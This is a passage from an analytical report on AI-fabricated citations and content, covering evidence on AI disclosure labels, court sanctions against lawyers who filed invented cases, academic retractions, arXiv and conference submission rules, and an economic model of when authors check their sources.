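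Neither of the main experiments tested labels on AI fabrications. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages before using them, and Altay and Gilardi took their false stories from fact-checking sites. No participant in either experiment had to decide whether to trust an invented source in an otherwise accurate article.

### The case for labels and the objections

Readers may reasonably want to know whether a person wrote the reply in an advice column, even if the advice is good. This is an argument for labels regardless of accuracy. A large majority of participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment wanted labels on AI-generated news.

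This argument is weaker if the label covers every use of AI. By Holzwarth and colleagues' latest estimate, nearly every new biomedical paper would then carry one, so readers would learn almost nothing from it. Meta has warned that a growing number of labels could risk "overwhelming people", PPC Land reported. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but the estimate gives its warning some support. The EU's code offers separate icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" content, which helps a little.

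Labels could also help developers filter training data. Authors currently declare AI use far too rarely for this to work. Removing every paper that disclosed AI use would have removed 76 of the 75,172 papers in He and Bu's sample. Machine-readable marks could cover much more text, including reviewed text with no visible notice. But Orrick notes that the code lets companies restrict their detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, and a rival developer may not qualify. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. Even then, filtering by these marks, like filtering with detectors, would select text by its origin and could keep falsehoods written by people.

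A more immediate objection is that labels penalise honest authors, who lose some of their readers' trust by disclosing AI use, while those who hide it usually lose nothing. He and Bu suggest that authors may fear harsher treatment by editors and reviewers, though they didn't survey authors. More specific labels could reduce the penalty, since it disappeared in the headline experiment when readers learned that AI had only improved the wording. But authors would then have a reason to describe any use of AI as editing, and an editor could rarely prove otherwise.

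Labels might also make unlabelled text look more trustworthy than it is. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that items without a warning gain credibility when other items carry one, even if participants know how the labelling works. The evidence for this "implied truth effect" comes largely from labels that mark news as false. Altay and Gilardi tested for it with AI labels in two experiments and found no significant effect in either. In the second, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The top of that interval is as large as the drop the labels caused, so the experiment doesn't rule the effect out.

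Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false content as false instead of only as AI-generated. Their "false" labels had more than three times the effect of AI labels, and wouldn't reduce belief in accurate AI-assisted articles. However, someone has to discover that a claim is false before labelling it, while a publisher can add an AI label when an article appears. A publisher could also state which checks it made, for example that an editor looked up every source and confirmed every quotation. Readers of the Sun-Times reading list would have learned more from a notice that nobody at the paper had reviewed it than from one that AI had helped write it.

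## Evidence on holding named authors responsible

Courts, journals and professional bodies mostly hold whoever signs a text responsible for its contents, whatever tool drafted it. A provenance label doesn't settle who is responsible for a false statement, because it records how the text was written. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing and lets judges punish those who skip it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, says that chatbots can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a text.

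Courts offer the best evidence on how the rule works in practice, because opposing lawyers look for each other's mistakes and judges usually explain penalties in public decisions.

### From one case to more than 2,300

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case, the airline argued that the claim came too late. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to draft a reply, which cited at least six non-existent court decisions. When the airline and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. According to *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), the client had a credible argument for extending the deadline, but the lawyers lost the chance to make it.

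Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about AI fabrications in April 2025. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on something an AI invented, usually a case citation. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and it covers warnings as well as penalties, so its total is not a count of punished lawyers.

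The database held 129 cases around the end of May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 712 by the end of December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Charlotin listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. The latest figure is 2,334, from an article of 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

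About two-thirds of the cases are American, partly because US court records are easier to obtain. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

### The people behind the filings

Lawyers account for fewer than half of the US cases in the database. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587.

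*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, examines 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes, so these figures don't show that small firms are more careless.

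Large firms have made the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an urgent brief with more than 40 faulty citations, including non-existent cases and misquoted ones. Opposing lawyers found the errors, and the firm wrote to the judge asking not to be sanctioned, according to freeCodeCamp, a programming-education site. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* describes another case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which opposing lawyers noticed five citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned three experienced litigators at a national firm.

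### What the penalties depend on

Most cases end without a recorded fine. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found a sum of money in 158 and a professional sanction in 116. The median sum was $3,000, including awards of opponents' legal fees. These cases, described by Rodriguez and Vaquill AI, show the range:

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Found the problem, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
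| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025) | Filed invented cases and quotations in four related lawsuits | $85,568 in opponents' fees and costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–2026) | Deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Filed invented quotations and gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Corrected a filing without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

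How a lawyer responds to an exposed error can matter as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer who signed it first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not admit using AI until the judges asked directly. The court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Leniency for candour gives lawyers a reason to correct errors quickly, but it also reduces the penalty for filing unchecked work and apologising later.

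Judges also use penalties other than fines. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Courts are often more lenient with people who have no lawyer. New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

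### Whether sanctions deter

Rodriguez reviewed 50 federal decisions on AI fabrications by lawyers and argues that sanctions have failed to deter, because cases kept multiplying after *Mata*. Several judges have written the same. Some lawyers clearly were not deterred. Five in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days.

The growing total is much weaker evidence about lawyers in general. The total depends on how many filings AI helps to write, how many of those contain a fabrication, how many fabrications a court notices, and how many of the resulting decisions Charlotin finds. Sanctions mainly affect the share of filings that contain a fabrication. If they halved that share while the number of AI-assisted filings tripled and courts became three times as likely to notice a fabrication, there would still be four and a half times as many cases.

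AI use among lawyers has grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for, and Charlotin now gets referrals and uses automated searches.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) raises an objection: if better detection explained the rise, people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a good argument against better searching by Charlotin as the whole explanation. But if a judge in 2024 didn't suspect that a citation was fake, there is no decision from that year for anyone to find.

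Charlotin adds some cases late. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) gives a total of 2,203 cases, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The other 939 must be from 2025 or earlier, but the database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin added more than 200 of the older cases after that.

The recent decline in reported cases may reflect cases that have not been added yet. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. If late additions raised the third-quarter figure by about a third, as they did the total for earlier years, it would reach almost 500 and the decline up to September would disappear.

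Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that sanctions work, and Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The evidence that models have improved is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had been the default for free ChatGPT users. The share of case citations that were fabricated fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They tested no models from after late 2025, however, and Queen and Zou found that several newer models rarely invent references.

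Tougher punishment is a less likely explanation, because courts seem to have punished a smaller share of cases. Langham (2026) counted monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Part of that drop could come from incomplete records or a larger share of people without lawyers.

Elrod writes that fabrications now often consist of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. A fall in the number of invented cases would therefore not necessarily mean fewer fabrications.

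Measuring deterrence properly would require comparing filings before and after a rule took effect, and nobody seems to have published such a study for any court. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), the law lecturer Oliver Roberts points out that US federal courts don't collect central statistics on AI sanctions. He argues that without them, nobody can tell whether larger penalties or orders to disclose AI use deter anyone. Researchers could still check random samples of filings from courts with and without disclosure orders, instead of relying on the cases that judges happened to write about.

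### Editors, preprints and conferences

Research has fewer formal penalties than the law, and the people who enforce them have less power to investigate. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on attacks on academic freedom, written by its two editors and deputy editor. The editorial cited non-existent articles and gave wrong journals and author names for others. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details to verify the references, but their answers didn't resolve its concerns. Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

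The publisher could act without establishing whether AI had invented the references. A finding of misconduct usually requires more evidence because it is a judgement about a person. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over allegations that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). The audits of research papers found that ordinary mistakes do produce references that look fabricated, so a faulty reference list alone is poor evidence against its author.

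Since 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators could not keep up. Rejected papers count towards the limit (闻乐, 2026), so an author whose paper is rejected loses half of that month's allowance.

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, before the cap, and about 42,000 in October, after it, according to 闻乐 and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, so the daily rate barely changed. One month is too short to judge the cap, and most authors probably never submitted more than two papers a month. The figures also don't measure fabrications, so they can't show whether authors now check their references more carefully.

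STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead requires each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but submissions are public and carry their names, and nobody may submit more than five. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says the reason for the rules is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Even with the new rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier years. A video can show that an author understands a proof, but not that the author has read the cited papers.

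### When checking pays

For an author who thinks only about costs, checking a text pays when

*C* < *p* × *q* × *L*.

Here *C* is the effort of checking, *p* the chance that the text contains an error, *q* the chance that somebody catches it, and *L* the loss to the author if they do.

Suppose a lawyer has GPT-5.1 draft a brief with 20 case citations. At the 6.57% error rate Liu and colleagues measured, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is about 74%. If opponents or judges catch half of such briefs, and the loss is the median of $3,000, the expected loss is about $1,100. Checking is therefore worthwhile if looking up 20 cases costs the lawyer $600 of working time.

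Now suppose a better model gets only 0.5% of citations wrong. The chance of an error falls to about 10% and the expected loss to about $140, so checking no longer pays. For checking to pay again, the loss would have to be about $12,600. Fixed fines therefore give authors less reason to check as models improve, and the number of fabrications in filings may fall more slowly than the models' error rates.

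The formula is useful for comparing remedies because they act on different parts of it:

- Fines raise *L*. Awards of the other side's legal fees also raise *q*, since they pay opponents to look for fabrications. Under Rule 11, US federal courts can normally award these fees only when a party asks for them, and the party must first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw the filing. Rodriguez proposes removing both restrictions for AI fabrications.
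- Public naming raises *L* without using much of a court's time. Some lawyers already collect colleagues' fake citations and post them online, according to a press report quoted by Currier. Publicity probably hurts a firm like Sullivan & Cromwell far more than a $3,000 fine would, but has little effect on someone who goes to court once.
- Mandatory checks by the author do little to *q* if nobody verifies that the author made them. They mainly make it harder to plead ignorance. Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations and quotations, and California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify them, as *Commit or Abstain?* reports. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered a similar rule and dropped it. Many commenters had told the court that existing rules already required accuracy.
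- Checks by courts and publishers can raise *q* a great deal, since most fabricated references now get past arXiv's moderators, for example. A conference that looks up every reference before publication leaves authors much less room for luck.
- Duties on AI developers lower *p* for every user at once.

Courts could automate part of the checking, but they would still need staff. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI checkers could find them. The best checker, based on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct, and that share would be lower in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer.

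The formula counts only the author's own loss. The client in *Mata* lost a chance to argue the case, and in the *ByoPlanet* lawsuits the other side's lawyers spent tens of thousands of dollars' worth of time on invented law. An author who ignores such losses will check too little, even when the formula is right about what is in the author's own interest. The formula also assumes that authors have some idea of *p*. Pfefferkorn notes that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools invent things, and a larger fine has no effect on someone who thinks the risk is zero.

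### Whether blaming the signer is enough

Pfefferkorn argues that the signer is ultimately responsible, but that overwork, weak support staff and misleading marketing all contribute to these errors. An overloaded lawyer in a small office has good reason to want a tool that promises to do the research. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most of the main companies selling these tools made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

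Institutions can be at fault as well as named authors. Deloitte repaid part of its fee as a firm, and South Africa's minister blamed the department's systems as well as its officials. *Testing Our Foundations* calls for authors, reviewers, conference chairs, editors and publishers to share responsibility for references. Liu and colleagues say sanctions are "reactive and unevenly applied" and leave the underlying causes in place.

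One reason to hold the signer responsible is that they can check the text before it does any harm, and they usually know better than anyone how it was written. If responsibility is spread across everyone who handled a text, each of them can assume that someone else checked the sources, much as the Sun-Times assumed its supplier had. Holding the signer responsible also doesn't excuse the others. In *Mata*, Judge Castel fined the law firm along with its lawyers. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* may test whether liability can extend to developers.

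The reply is convincing for professionals. A lawyer charges for knowing the law, has access to legal databases, and can still easily look up a case even if a tool was falsely advertised. A duty on publishers or developers can then add a second check without replacing the professional's own.

The case for holding named authors responsible is much less convincing for people who represent themselves, the largest group in the American data. Many court decisions are available only through paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis, so these people may be unable to check a citation even if they know they should. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to court decisions, court guides that warn about invented citations, and automatic verification in the free versions of chatbots. They point to Canada, where a free database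 covers most court decisions, so judges can reasonably expect anyone to check that a case exists.
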